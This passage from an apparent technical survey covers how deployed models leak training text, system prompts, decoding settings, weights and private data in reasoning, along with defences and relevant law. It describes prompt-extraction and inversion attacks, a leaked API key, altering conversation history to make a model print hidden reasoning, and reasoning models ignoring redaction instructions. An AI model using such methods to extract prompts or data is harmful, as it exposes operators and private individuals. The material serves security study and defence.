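The strength of a match as evidence depends on how predictable the text is, as well as how long it is. Many 10-token phrases are easy to predict, but a model is unlikely to produce a particular ten-digit phone number by chance, so a short match can be stronger evidence for a phone number than for ordinary prose.

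### Capping the length of prompts and answers

Carlini and colleagues suggest that operators could reduce extraction by limiting prompt length, at least until attackers find stronger methods. In their tests, cutting the prompt from 450 tokens to 50 roughly halved the share of passages they could extract. But a limit would also stop customers from submitting long documents, and the Harry Potter experiment showed that a short prompt is enough to extract heavily memorised text.

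Limiting the length of answers is weaker protection. It makes a long passage less likely to appear in a single answer, but an attacker can ask the model to continue. Ahmed and colleagues found that requesting shorter answers helped them avoid refusals and output filters, so a limit might even make some filters less effective.

A limit on the number of queries caps $n$. If a passage has a 1% chance of appearing in each answer, a user restricted to ten attempts has a 9.6% chance of seeing it, compared with 63% for 100 attempts. The limit does little to protect passages that appear in most answers, and an attacker may be able to get around it by spreading queries over several accounts.

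### Blocking exact copies

Operators can also compare the output with the training data and block any match. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has an option to block suggestions if about 150 characters match public code. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduces a stricter filter, MemFree, to test how well this approach can work.

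MemFree checks each token before the model outputs it. If the token would complete a ten-token run on a list taken from the training data, MemFree removes it from the choices and selects another. The list is stored in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a listed run but occasionally flags an unlisted one, which is then blocked too. For the 800-gigabyte Pile, the filter took up 1.6 gigabytes.

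MemFree blocks every listed run of ten tokens, but a near-copy can pass. Suppose the model is reproducing a memorised text and the filter replaces the tenth token. Every run of ten that includes the replacement differs from the original, so the model can reproduce the next nine tokens correctly before the filter acts again. The output could match the original in nine out of ten tokens.

Ippolito and colleagues found that models did produce such near-copies, with altered spelling, punctuation or spacing, although MemFree still made outputs much less similar to the training text on average. Copilot's filter also missed some near-copies, occasionally when no one was trying to evade it. Small stylistic changes to a prompt made Copilot return well-known code in a slightly different form. In tests without a filter, counting near-copies as much as doubled the number of passages that the researchers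 classed as memorised. The researchers caution that their similarity score may not match human judgement.

This kind of filter works poorly for personal data. To save space, the researchers listed only runs that appeared at least ten times in the Pile, so the list would omit a phone number that appeared once. Listing every run would take 40.5 gigabytes. Even then, a number shorter than ten tokens would trigger the filter only if the words around it also matched. Blocking can also reveal information, since an answer that stops abruptly in the middle of a passage suggests that the passage is on the list.

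### Newer decoding methods

Later methods try to prevent near-copies by changing how the model chooses its words. *SCOPE* (Zhang, Hu and Wan, 2025) uses an auxiliary network to break each of the model's internal vectors into thousands of features, identifies those more active on copyrighted text than on general text, and sets them to zero while the model writes.

Each method's score was how often its output was less similar to the source than the output of a randomly chosen alternative method. On book passages, SCOPE scored 70.9% with the model Gemma 2, and MemFree scored 49.0%. Gemma 2's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only from 67.3% to 66.7%. Because the similarity scores are relative, they don't measure how much copied text remains.

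*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) combines the main model with a smaller one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each step, the software raises each model's token probabilities to a power that sets that model's weight, multiplies the two results for each token, and rescales the products to sum to one. It gives the smaller model more weight when the two models' probabilities differ strongly, which may mean that the main model is repeating its training text.

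For example, suppose there are two possible tokens, and the main model gives the memorised token a probability of 0.99 while the smaller model gives it 0.01. With equal weights, the combined probability is 0.5. If this happened at every token of a 50-token passage, the chance of reproducing the passage would fall from about 61% to less than one in a quadrillion.

In tests on 16 copyrighted novels, the method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the main model and the smaller one. Pairing Llama 3.1 70B with a 1.8-billion-parameter model made generation take about 10% longer.

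The method also mathematically limits how far the combined model's answers can differ from the smaller model's. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy this type of limit, called near access-freeness, and still enable verbatim copying. The limit applies to one prompt at a time, so it gives no guarantee against someone who combines the answers to many prompts. According to the paper, the limit may still be useful in practice.

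Stricter controls can also block legitimate uses. *SHIELD* (2024) reports that some models reproduced copyrighted text while withholding text in the public domain. A filter that detects memorised text cannot determine whether the user is entitled to it unless the operator also supplies the text's legal status.

### Copyright and data-protection law

Memorised text raises two copyright questions: whether a model's answer is an unlawful copy, and whether the model itself is one. Ahmed and colleagues describe how courts had ruled differently on these questions by January 2026. In the US, the judges in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* found that training a language model can be fair use, an exception to copyright, within limits. Both noted that the authors who sued had not presented compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their books. In Germany, a music-rights society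 brought *GEMA v. OpenAI*, and the court ruled that both the outputs and the memorised text inside the model can infringe copyright. That ruling was under appeal in January 2026.

Extraction experiments supply the kind of evidence the US cases lacked, but they don't help every author. In a 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues argue that Llama 3.1 70B may legally be a derivative work of the few books it has largely memorised. US courts can award up to $150,000 per infringed work and order the destruction of infringing copies, which might include the model. But the researchers found little memorisation of most books, so they think authors would struggle to bring such claims as a group.

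How easily someone can extract the text may also matter. The case against a developer is stronger if a simple request produces a protected passage than if a user needs thousands of attempts. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) examines how copyright law should treat a work that a model reproduces only sometimes.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded in its *Opinion 28/2024* that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous under data-protection law. To treat it as anonymous, its developer must show that there is only an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model itself, or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Regulators decide case by case, considering all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use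 to get the data.

If a model fails this test, data-protection law can apply to the model as well as to the original records. An output filter can help reduce the risk from queries, but it doesn't stop someone who has the model's files from extracting the records. A developer who publishes the weights therefore has to rely on the model not having memorised them.

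## System prompts and settings revealed by outputs

A model can repeat a training record only if it has memorised that record, but it receives the system prompt as input every time it answers. The prompt affects the probability of every token, so an answer contains evidence about the prompt even without quoting it.

Suppose a shop's chatbot uses one of two system prompts. At some point in an answer, the word "sustainable" has a probability of 0.03 under prompt A and 0.02 under prompt B. If the word appears, the odds that the shop uses A rise by a factor of 1.5. Ten independent clues of that strength would multiply the odds by about 58. For someone who can see the probabilities, the single figure 0.03 already points to A.

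In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested how a word's effect on a model's next-token probabilities changes with distance. They replaced one word in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia texts with a synonym and compared the probabilities before and after. When the replaced word was far back in the text, the probabilities of the most likely tokens barely changed, but many of the binary digits encoding the full list of probabilities still did. The full list therefore depends on distant words, although the test doesn't show that anyone could recover those words from it.

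### Reconstructing a prompt from token probabilities

Morris and colleagues trained a second model, called an inverter, to reconstruct prompts from output probabilities. They ran about 2.3 million prompts through Llama 2 7B and, for each one, recorded the probabilities of all 32,000 tokens at the first position of the answer. The inverter learned to reconstruct each prompt from that single list.

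The attack recovered 27% of new prompts word for word, and 23% when used on the chat version of Llama 2. When it made mistakes, it often kept the form of the prompt but got the names wrong. For example, it turned a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* into one about J.D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*.

The attack needs almost the whole list of token probabilities, and it recovered prompts poorly when given only those of the most likely tokens. If a service hides the probabilities but offers logit bias, an attacker can rebuild the list by searching for the smallest bias that makes each token the most likely. At 16 queries per token, a vocabulary of 32,000 would take 512,000 queries for a single prompt.

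In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) made the attack cheaper and more accurate. They used the low-dimensional structure of the logits to work from only part of the list of logprobs. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimate that an attacker would need about 4,600 logprobs per position instead of 100,277.

Their method, PILS, uses the saving to include more positions. Later positions help because a model often restates parts of the prompt as it answers. In one example, the inverter could recover the word "afraid" only after the answer had mentioned "fear". With logprobs from 64 positions, PILS exactly recovered 51% of prompts to Llama 2 Chat. It recovered 60% of a separate collection of coding prompts, but only 13% of a collection of human-written conversation prompts.

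Most of these were user prompts. System prompts were much harder to recover. On a 0-to-100 measure of token overlap between the recovered and true prompts, PILS scored 89 on ordinary prompts but 34 on system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, where people publish customised chatbots. Further training on 50 of the store's prompts raised the system-prompt score to 44. Nazir and colleagues suggest that developers' training discourages chat models from revealing system messages.

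### Reconstructing a prompt from text alone

Morris and colleagues wrote that the only foolproof protection against prompt recovery was to return text without probabilities and set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its top token. Their attempt to reconstruct prompts from a single text answer had recovered none exactly.

In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) recovered prompts much more successfully by using 64 answers per prompt. Each answer omits some of the prompt's content, and the others supply part of what is missing. They trained their inverter, output2prompt, on only 30,000 prompts. The table compares the three methods on short prompts to Llama 2 Chat, taken from the same collection as the training prompts.

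| Method | What the attacker needs for each prompt | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | The probability of every token at one position | 23% |
| Nazir and colleagues | About 4,200 logprobs at each of 64 positions | 51% |
| Zhang and colleagues | The text of 64 answers | 21% |

To recover system prompts, Zhang and colleagues asked each chatbot four ordinary questions, such as what it could be used for, and requested 16 short answers to each. A filter for suspicious requests probably wouldn't block these questions. Setting the temperature to zero wouldn't stop the attack either, because the attacker can still get varied answers by asking different questions.

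The recovered system prompts matched the originals more in meaning than in wording. Output2prompt's token overlap was 38 out of 100 when Nazir and colleagues tested it on prompts from the GPT Store. Zhang and colleagues argue that someone copying a chatbot needs only a prompt that works similarly. They measure similarity mainly by cosine similarity, which compares numerical summaries of two texts' meanings. This measure is lenient, since requests for the prompt that never recovered one exactly still averaged 86 out of 100.

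In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) tried the same task from a single answer. They trained an inverter to write backwards, predicting each token from the ones after it. It recovered user prompts of about 25 to 30 tokens fairly well from the answers of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but did much less well on answers from Llama 2 7B. Their "exact match" score of 65% can't be the share of whole prompts recovered, because it is higher than their score for matching individual tokens.

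### The hidden-word experiment

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, tested whether a single secret in a prompt influences unrelated writing, rather than trying to recover the prompt's text as inverters do. They gave a model a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", told it not to mention the word or hint at it, and asked for a short story. They then showed a reader, by default another copy of the same model, two stories written with different secrets and asked which one went with a given word. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

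No story contained its secret word, but the readers often chose correctly. When the secret word was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 described a stringed instrument whose wood had a warm amber glow. The table shows how often the readers were right.

| Writer | Story | Story, told to avoid all associations | Long joke | Essay | Short joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79% | 27% | 57% | 71% | 50% |
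| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% | 60% | 53% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 48% | 70% | 51% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 26% | 72% | 45% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% | 43% | 50% | 50% |

Two other models, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 64% and 45% on stories. Opus matched DeepSeek's stories correctly 87% of the time, so the clues did not work only between copies of the same model. In a harder test, the reader had up to 20 guesses to name the word without being given any options. It succeeded for 14 of 30 texts by Opus and one of 30 by GPT-5.4.

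Scores far below 50% also mean that the stories leak the secret, because a reader who picks the wrong story 91% of the time could reach 91% accuracy by switching to the other one. When the researchers told models to avoid every association with the word, most chose subjects conspicuously far from it. Opus, hiding "patience", wrote about a man smashing plates and speeding. Sonnet set at least 10 of its 15 stories in lighthouses, but set the story whose secret was "lighthouse" elsewhere. To exploit this pattern, a reader must know or guess that the writer is avoiding the word. The stronger instruction did protect the exact word, as successful open guesses across all seven models fell from 45 of 210 to 2 of 210.

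The 420 comparisons per model are less evidence than they seem, because they evidently reuse the same 15 stories. Pairing 15 stories in every possible way, in both orders and with each word as the target, gives exactly 420 comparisons. The results held up when Holtzman and West switched to 15 randomly chosen nouns, though the four models that had scored above 70% then scored between 60% and 70%.

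#### Length and freedom of choice

Readers could not detect the secrets in short jokes of about 12 words. Jokes of about 450 words did leak secrets for some models, which suggests that longer text gives a secret more chances to affect the output. But essays of about 380 words leaked clearly only from Llama 4, so length alone is not enough. A story requires a setting, characters and events, and the secret can influence any of those choices, whereas a five-paragraph essay has a fixed structure. The short jokes also left little to choose. Opus, for example, told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets.

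The experiment therefore doesn't establish a safe length. It also used single words as secrets and creative writing as the task, so its percentages don't apply to a customer-service bot with a page of instructions.

Many short answers together can reveal information about a system prompt that a single answer does not. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, gave a model a system prompt that described a secret desire to harm the user but told the model to act helpful and honest. The model then answered everyday moral questions in two or three sentences, and filters removed any answer that looked unusual.

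To detect the prompt, Amram used a base model, which has not been trained to act as an assistant. It calculated how probable each answer was after a description of a secretly harmful assistant and after a neutral description. The differences, summed over 30 answers, separated the two kinds of assistant with an AUC of 0.94. The model that wrote the answers scored only 0.36 when Amram showed it both prompts and asked which one it had been given for each answer.

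This method tests a guess about the prompt rather than recovering its text, so the investigator must already have a good idea of what the prompt might contain. It is therefore more useful to an auditor checking for a particular hidden instruction than to a competitor who knows nothing about the prompt.

### Inferring decoding settings

Text can also reveal how the serving software selects tokens. Under top-k sampling, the software considers only the $k$ most likely tokens, so the rest never appear. Under top-p sampling, it keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

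Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues inferred both settings by counting words (*Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*, 2023). They chose prompts that many words could complete about equally well, sent each prompt repeatedly, and counted the different first words in the outputs. If repeated requests for a random adverb and for a random noun both level off at 40 different words, the service is probably using top-k sampling with $k$ = 40.

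Under top-p sampling, the number of different tokens that can appear changes with the prompt. Suppose a model gives each of the 12 months a probability of 1/12, and only ten ever appear. Nine months have a combined probability of 0.75 and ten have 0.83, so $p$ must be above 0.75 and no higher than 0.83.

In tests on four open models with $k$ between 1 and 500, 71% to 81% of the estimates of $k$ were within five of the true value. For ChatGPT, four prompts gave estimates of $p$ between 0.74 and 0.86, averaging 0.81. Nobody outside OpenAI could check that figure, and it depends on ChatGPT and a version of GPT-3 assigning similar probabilities to the same words. When Ippolito and colleagues repeatedly asked ChatGPT to roll a 20-sided die, it gave only 14 of the 20 numbers. The sampling method, a tendency from training to avoid certain answers, or both could explain the missing numbers.

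An attacker who knows the model's original probabilities can work out the temperature. Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, a ratio of 2, but the service outputs the first token four times as often as the second. The difference between the tokens' logits is the logarithm of this ratio, and temperature divides that difference, so the temperature is $\ln 2/\ln 4$, or 0.5.

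*Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (Naseh, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that uses the original probabilities of the top two tokens to identify the token-selection method and its settings, including combinations of methods. The attack cost between $0.80 and $40 for four versions of GPT-3. The researchers had chosen the settings themselves, so they were not attacking a company's product.

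These settings can be expensive to find because people have to read and rate the text each one produces. Naseh and colleagues calculate that comparing nine configurations could cost $63,000. Their proposed defence shifted an attacker's estimates of temperature and $p$ by about 0.1 on average, with little effect on their measure of text quality.

### Direct requests, error messages and self-descriptions

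Attackers can often extract a system prompt without statistics, by wording a request so that the model outputs it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried publicly known requests of this kind on 1,200 applications, 200 from each of six commercial platforms. They extracted prompts from 1,064 of them (89%), and from more than 80% on every platform.

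Every leaked prompt revealed how the application worked, in enough detail to copy it. Of these prompts, 2.9% also included developers' personal details, and 1.6% included access credentials. One popular travel planner's prompt contained the key to its mapping service, so anyone who extracted the prompt could use the service at the developer's expense.

Error messages and version strings disclose configuration without anyone having to persuade the model to reveal it. An error message may include the maximum input length, and a response field may include the exact model version or the name of the serving software. Like the spam scores in Proofpoint's email headers, these details can reach users because nobody removed them. They are usually accurate because ordinary software copies them from its settings.

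A model's description of itself is less reliable, because the model generates it like any other text. It may name the wrong developer if its training data contains another company's chatbot conversations, or give a false name because the system prompt assigns one. It can also invent a plausible system prompt. Yang and colleagues therefore asked developers to confirm leaks where possible. Otherwise, they sent the same request ten times and required at least seven consistent answers, which two researchers reviewed. Consistency is good evidence but not proof, since a model can repeat an invention or a decoy that its operator planted.

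### Protecting system prompts

The most common defence is an instruction not to reveal the prompt. About 52% of the leaking applications that Yang and colleagues found had one. Such instructions often fail, but their failure rate can't be calculated from these data because the researchers couldn't see the prompts of applications that didn't leak. In Holtzman and West's experiment, telling the model to keep the word secret lowered the reader's success rate by 20 to 27 percentage points for three models and made no difference for Opus.

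Yang and colleagues also compared defences on open models, using 50 system prompts and 200 extraction requests per model. Another language model scored, from 1 to 10, how much of the prompt leaked and how good the answers to normal questions were. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Answer quality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Protective text added to the prompt (three versions) | 5.6 to 7.1 | 7.1 to 7.6 |
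| Decoy prompt | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| Output check | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| Learned vectors in place of the written prompt (two versions) | 1.1 | 4.4 to 5.3 |

The output check looked for statistical signs that an answer revealed the prompt. It blocked more leaks on Llama 2, reducing leakage to 2.6, but answer quality was only 4.0 because the check often mistook normal answers for leaks. A simpler check could search for the prompt's exact words, but it would miss a paraphrase or translation. Neither check is designed for inversion, which works on answers that look normal.

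Replacing the written prompt with learned vectors stopped most direct extraction, but the vectors reproduced the effect of the original instructions imperfectly. Yang and colleagues kept the written prompt and added learned vectors that direct the model's attention to the secrecy instruction. They report similar protection, with answer quality more than 33% higher on average. Developers who use a model through an API can't add such vectors themselves because they need access to the model's internals.

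Decoys worked better against thematic leaks than against direct requests. When Holtzman and West told Llama 4 to focus on a second word instead of the secret, the reader detected the real secret 51% of the time, down from 79%, and detected the decoy 71% of the time. The same instruction did not help Sonnet.

Operators can also watch for a series of related requests. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector that does this in about 33 milliseconds per query. Against two attacks that adjust each request based on the previous answer, the detector cut complete leaks to at most 1% and partial leaks to between 1% and 9%. It has less evidence to use when a single request succeeds, or when the attacker asks only ordinary questions like those output2prompt uses.

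Error messages are easier to fix. The service can show users a generic message with a reference number and keep the details in an internal log. Outside developers then have to contact the operator to diagnose some faults.

The most dependable way to protect passwords, keys and personal details is to leave them out of the prompt. The travel planner's software could have stored the mapping key and added it to each request, so that the model never received it. Operators can also enforce spending limits and access rights in ordinary software, where a leaked prompt doesn't weaken them. But they can't leave out the instructions the model needs to run the application, so a determined competitor may still be able to copy those instructions.

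## Explanations and reasoning as additional outputs

Operators usually don't want users to see system prompts and error messages, but they provide explanations deliberately because people affected by a decision often want to know how the model made it. A rejected loan applicant may ask which figures counted against them, and a programmer may want to see how a chatbot arrived at a faulty piece of code. A useful explanation describes part of the model's calculation, so it also gives attackers information they want.

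A classifier can return several kinds of explanation with its decision. A gradient-based explanation estimates, for each input feature, how much the score would change if that feature rose slightly. An example-based explanation lists the training records that most influenced the decision. A counterfactual describes a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision, such as £2,000 more income.

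### Gradients and the model's weights

The gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere and equals its weights. The two-feature logistic regression from the equation-solving example has weights of 2 and −2 and an offset of −1. If the service returns the gradient of the logit as its explanation, the result is (2, −2) for any input. If it returns the gradient of the probability $p$, each weight is multiplied by $p(1-p)$, and an attacker who sees $p$ can divide by that factor to recover the weights. At the input (0, 0), $p$ is 0.2689 and the explanation is (0.3932, −0.3932). Dividing by 0.2689 × 0.7311 gives 2 and −2. Both features are 0 at this input, so the offset is the logit of $p$, which is −1.

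The attacker has used one query instead of the three that equation solving needed, and one is enough however many features the model has.

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended this to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. At any input, the gradient is the sum of the contributions of the neurons that are switched on:

$$\nabla f(x) = \sum_{i \text{ on}} w_i A_i$$

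Here $A_i$ is the list of neuron $i$'s input weights and $w_i$ is the weight on its output. Like the code-breaking attacks on ReLU networks, this one looks for switching points, where the gradient jumps by one neuron's contribution:

1. Choose a random line through the input space.
2. Compare the gradients at points along it, halving the interval repeatedly to close in on a jump.
3. Subtract the gradient on one side from the gradient on the other. The difference is $w_iA_i$ for one neuron, except that its sign may be wrong.
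4. Continue along the line until every neuron has produced a jump.
5. Use the network's ordinary outputs to set up linear equations for the signs.

A gradient explanation gives the attacker each slope directly, so they don't have to estimate it from tiny differences between outputs. Milli and colleagues proved that their attack needs a number of queries roughly proportional to $h\log h$ for $h$ hidden neurons, regardless of the number of input features. The proof requires the neurons' weight vectors to be linearly independent, so it doesn't cover networks with more hidden neurons than input features.

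For larger networks, researchers trained a copy to match both the target's outputs and its gradients. A copy of a convolutional network for handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without. For two larger photograph classifiers, gradients cut the number of queries needed to reach 75% accuracy by a factor of about ten. Fewer queries were needed partly because each answer contained more information. A gradient for one digit image has at least 784 numbers, one per pixel, while an ordinary answer has ten scores.

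The attacker did not need suitable images either. With random noise as input, 10 gradient queries produced a digit classifier with 84% accuracy, while 10,000 ordinary queries produced one with 71%. According to *Cutpurse* (2026), other research has found that feature-importance scores also reduce the number of queries needed for membership inference and for evading a classifier.

Milli and colleagues attacked their own models through a hypothetical interface, so their results don't show that any company had exposed a model this way. They also tested SmoothGrad, a popular variant that averages the gradients at many slightly altered copies of the input. It made practically no difference to the attack.

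### Explanations that identify training records

Gradients can also reveal membership. Training tends to push the boundary between classes away from the training records, so small changes to one of them barely affect its score, and its gradient consists of small numbers. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) uses this tendency in an attack that calculates the variance of the numbers in an explanation and treats low variance as a sign of membership.

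The attack worked on shopping histories and Texas hospital stays, which had hundreds or thousands of features and 100 classes. It failed on photographs, because gradients vary widely from image to image whether or not the images were in the training set. It also did no better than guessing on census and diabetes records, which had few features and whose models barely overfitted.

An attacker who already knew the loss gained nothing further from the explanation. The explanation matters more if a service returns a label and a gradient but withholds the scores, because the attacker can then also use the gradient to test membership.

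SmoothGrad made this attack no better than guessing, although it had not hindered model extraction. Shokri and colleagues attribute the protection to the altered inputs, which differ from the data the model normally handles and can make the explanation less faithful. An operator who chooses smoothed gradients for privacy may therefore give users worse explanations and still leave the model open to extraction.

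Example-based explanations reveal training data directly because they contain training records. The method that Shokri and colleagues studied measures a record's influence by comparing the model's loss on the user's input with and without that record in training. It then returns the most influential records. A training record often strongly influences the model's prediction for that same record, so an attacker can submit someone's record and check whether the explanation includes it. If it does, the record was in the training data.

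The table shows how often a training record appeared in its own explanation.

| Training data | Top record only | Top 5 records | Top 10 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and fish photographs | 16% | 24% | 28% |
| Diabetic patients | 33% | 63% | 75% |
| Census income | 10% | 21% | 28% |

An attacker who starts with no training records can collect the ones that the explanations return. When the data had many features, the researchers could reconstruct almost the whole training set by choosing queries that avoided records they had already seen.

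Unusual people were often more exposed. Among diabetic patients under ten, 61% of records appeared as their own top explanation, compared with 33% overall. The 61% figure is rough because these children made up only 0.2% of the data, or about four records in each training set of 2,000. Rarity did not always increase the risk. None of the census records of people under 20 appeared as their own top explanation, probably because almost all of these people had low incomes, which made them easy for the model to predict.

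### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual can reveal as much about a simple model as a gradient can. The model in the running example outputs "yes" when $2x_1 - 2x_2 - 1$ is at least zero, so it outputs "no" for the input (0, 0). The nearest input that gets a "yes", by straight-line distance, is (0.25, −0.25). The shortest path to the boundary meets it at a right angle, so the direction of the change shows that the weights are in the ratio 1 to −1. The new input lies on the boundary, so the boundary is $x_1 - x_2 = 0.5$. The attacker can now predict every label, but the scale of the weights, and therefore the scores, remains unknown.

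*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that one such counterfactual is enough for any linear classifier, however many features it has. This result depends on how the service measures distance. If the service instead minimises the sum of the changes to all the features, it can answer (0.5, 0), which changes only one feature. Many different boundaries pass through that point, so the attacker needs more queries. The paper shows that $p+1$ counterfactuals are enough in this case for a model with $p$ features.

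Their proofs assume that features can take any value and that the service returns the exact nearest point. Real services may round the answer or restrict it to realistic changes. Some methods create a different problem by using a real person's record as the counterfactual. An applicant who asks what a successful application would have looked like might then receive another person's actual application.

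Counterfactuals can reveal training-set membership even to someone who cannot query the model. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treated a set of counterfactuals as synthetic data and successfully applied attacks designed for such data. Query limits and monitoring would not stop an attacker who gathered the counterfactuals from other customers.

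Training with differential privacy helps protect the training data, but *Explanations Leak* (2026) reports that exposing counterfactuals can substantially weaken that protection. The mathematical limit on leakage still holds for counterfactuals calculated from the trained model alone, though an attack may come closer to it. The limit does not hold if the explanation method also uses the training records. Such a method needs its own guarantee, and *DeepLeak* (2026) cites an algorithm that generates counterfactuals with differential privacy.

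### Private data in reasoning text

Many language models generate intermediate steps before answering because this improves their results on difficult problems. This reasoning is ordinary output text, so it can repeat anything in the prompt, including details that the final answer leaves out.

*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri et al., 2025) tested 13 open models as personal assistants. Each assistant received one of 20 invented profiles, with 26 details such as age and health conditions. It had to decide which details to share in situations such as booking a restaurant or a medical appointment. Its instructions were to replace personal details in its reasoning with placeholders.

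The reasoning models mostly did not follow this instruction. DeepSeek-R1, the most compliant, used placeholders in about 5% of its reasoning texts, and the others did so in about 1% or fewer. Private details appeared in 19% to 78% of the texts, depending on the model. In about three-quarters of the 100 leaks the researchers examined, the model wrote down the detail while deciding whether to share it.

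The assistant's owner already knows these details, so the harm comes when someone else can read the reasoning. On average, part of the reasoning appeared in the final answer 5.55% of the time. Green and colleagues also added an instruction for the model to repeat its reasoning. In 24.7% of cases, this revealed at least one detail that a similar attack on the system prompt had missed.

When researchers forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the privacy score for the answers rose by about 10 percentage points, but the share of reasoning texts containing private data also rose, by about 12 points. Someone who checked only the answers would have concluded that longer reasoning was safer. The researchers extended the reasoning by inserting phrases such as "But, wait", which may have contributed to the models' caution.

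Green and colleagues then replaced the private details in the reasoning before the model wrote its answer. On average, this raised the privacy of answers by about 3 points but lowered the models' usefulness by about 8. An operator could avoid that loss of usefulness by redacting only the copy of the reasoning it shows to users, although the redaction would have to catch every private detail.

Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, tested whether models disclose other people's data. In a typical test, a patient logged in to a hospital portal asked about another patient. The system prompt contained three invented records and a rule against disclosing one person's data to another. In all four model families that could reason, 3% to 49% of complete replies withheld protected data from the answer but included it in the reasoning. Adding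 an instruction not to repeat personal data while reasoning made no significant difference.

Turning on reasoning reduced the share of Qwen3 8B's answers that leaked data, from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies leaked data in the answer or the reasoning. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked data in its answers but exposed protected records in half its replies.

Hiding the reasoning would prevent many of these leaks, but the reasoning still affects what the user sees. When Otroshi Shahreza asked Qwen3 32B whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis, the model refused to answer for 75% of people with a diagnosis and 25% of people without one. The model had checked the person's record before refusing, so a refusal tripled the odds that the person had a diagnosis.

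Hidden reasoning can also resurface in later answers if the software keeps it in the conversation. When the model Olmo 3 7B Think had leaked a record only in its reasoning, it repeated part of that record in 8 of 57 follow-up answers. Holtzman and West's hidden-word experiment is only indirect evidence of such leaks, because it put the secrets in prompts and did not test hidden reasoning.

### Training a copy on reasoning

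Reasoning is also valuable to a competitor who wants to train an imitation. Suppose a model has to find the largest number that divides both 1,071 and 462. The imitation can learn little from the answer, 21, because it doesn't show how to solve the problem with other numbers. The reasoning might show that dividing 1,071 by 462 leaves a remainder of 147, dividing 462 by 147 leaves 21, and dividing 147 by 21 leaves 0. An imitation trained to reproduce these steps on many such problems can learn the method.

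Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Green and colleagues describe how the success of the open model DeepSeek-R1 led developers to use distillation to turn ordinary Llama and Qwen models into reasoning models. Distillation requires only text, so withholding logprobs does not prevent it.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a support article from 2026, describes industrial-scale unauthorised distillation through thousands of fake accounts. The company argues that the resulting models can acquire dangerous capabilities without the safeguards that limit their misuse. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to stop rivals copying its models, but that doesn't make the safety concern wrong, since a copier can leave out any safeguard.

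### What providers show

By late 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offered the raw reasoning of its hosted models. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* says that no display setting returns it. OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models*, which covers GPT-5.5 and predates GPT-6, says that developers can get summaries instead. By contrast, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks companies that serve its open-weight gpt-oss models through one common type of interface to return the full reasoning unless a customer excludes it.

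| Model | Reasoning returned by default | Available on request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | Summary, when reasoning is on | No readable text |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and newer Claude models | No readable text | Summary |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | No readable text | Summary |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Full reasoning | No reasoning |

Anthropic says that summaries keep the benefits of reasoning while preventing misuse. Its reason for returning no text at all is that the answer starts to appear sooner. OpenAI does not explain in its guide why it withholds the raw text, but says that organisations may have to verify their identity to get summaries from its latest models.

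Anthropic's interface also returns an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer's software sends back so that the model can continue the conversation. Anthropic found that users could still get the model to print its reasoning by altering earlier parts of a conversation, so it now checks that those parts are unchanged. The check covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only accounts created since 31 August 2026 on four other models. Developers who edit earlier messages for legitimate reasons, such as shortening a long conversation, have to adapt their software or let the model continue without its previous reasoning.

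On some models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked account, can now use the encrypted copy. Anthropic made this change partly to protect privacy, because the reasoning may contain private information and people sometimes share or leak transcripts.

Summaries probably reveal less than full reasoning because they leave out many of the steps, but how much less is unclear. Green et al. and Otroshi Shahreza both measured raw reasoning from open models, so their percentages do not apply to summaries. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, which may include a person's diagnosis when the question is about it.

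### The conflict between explanation and secrecy

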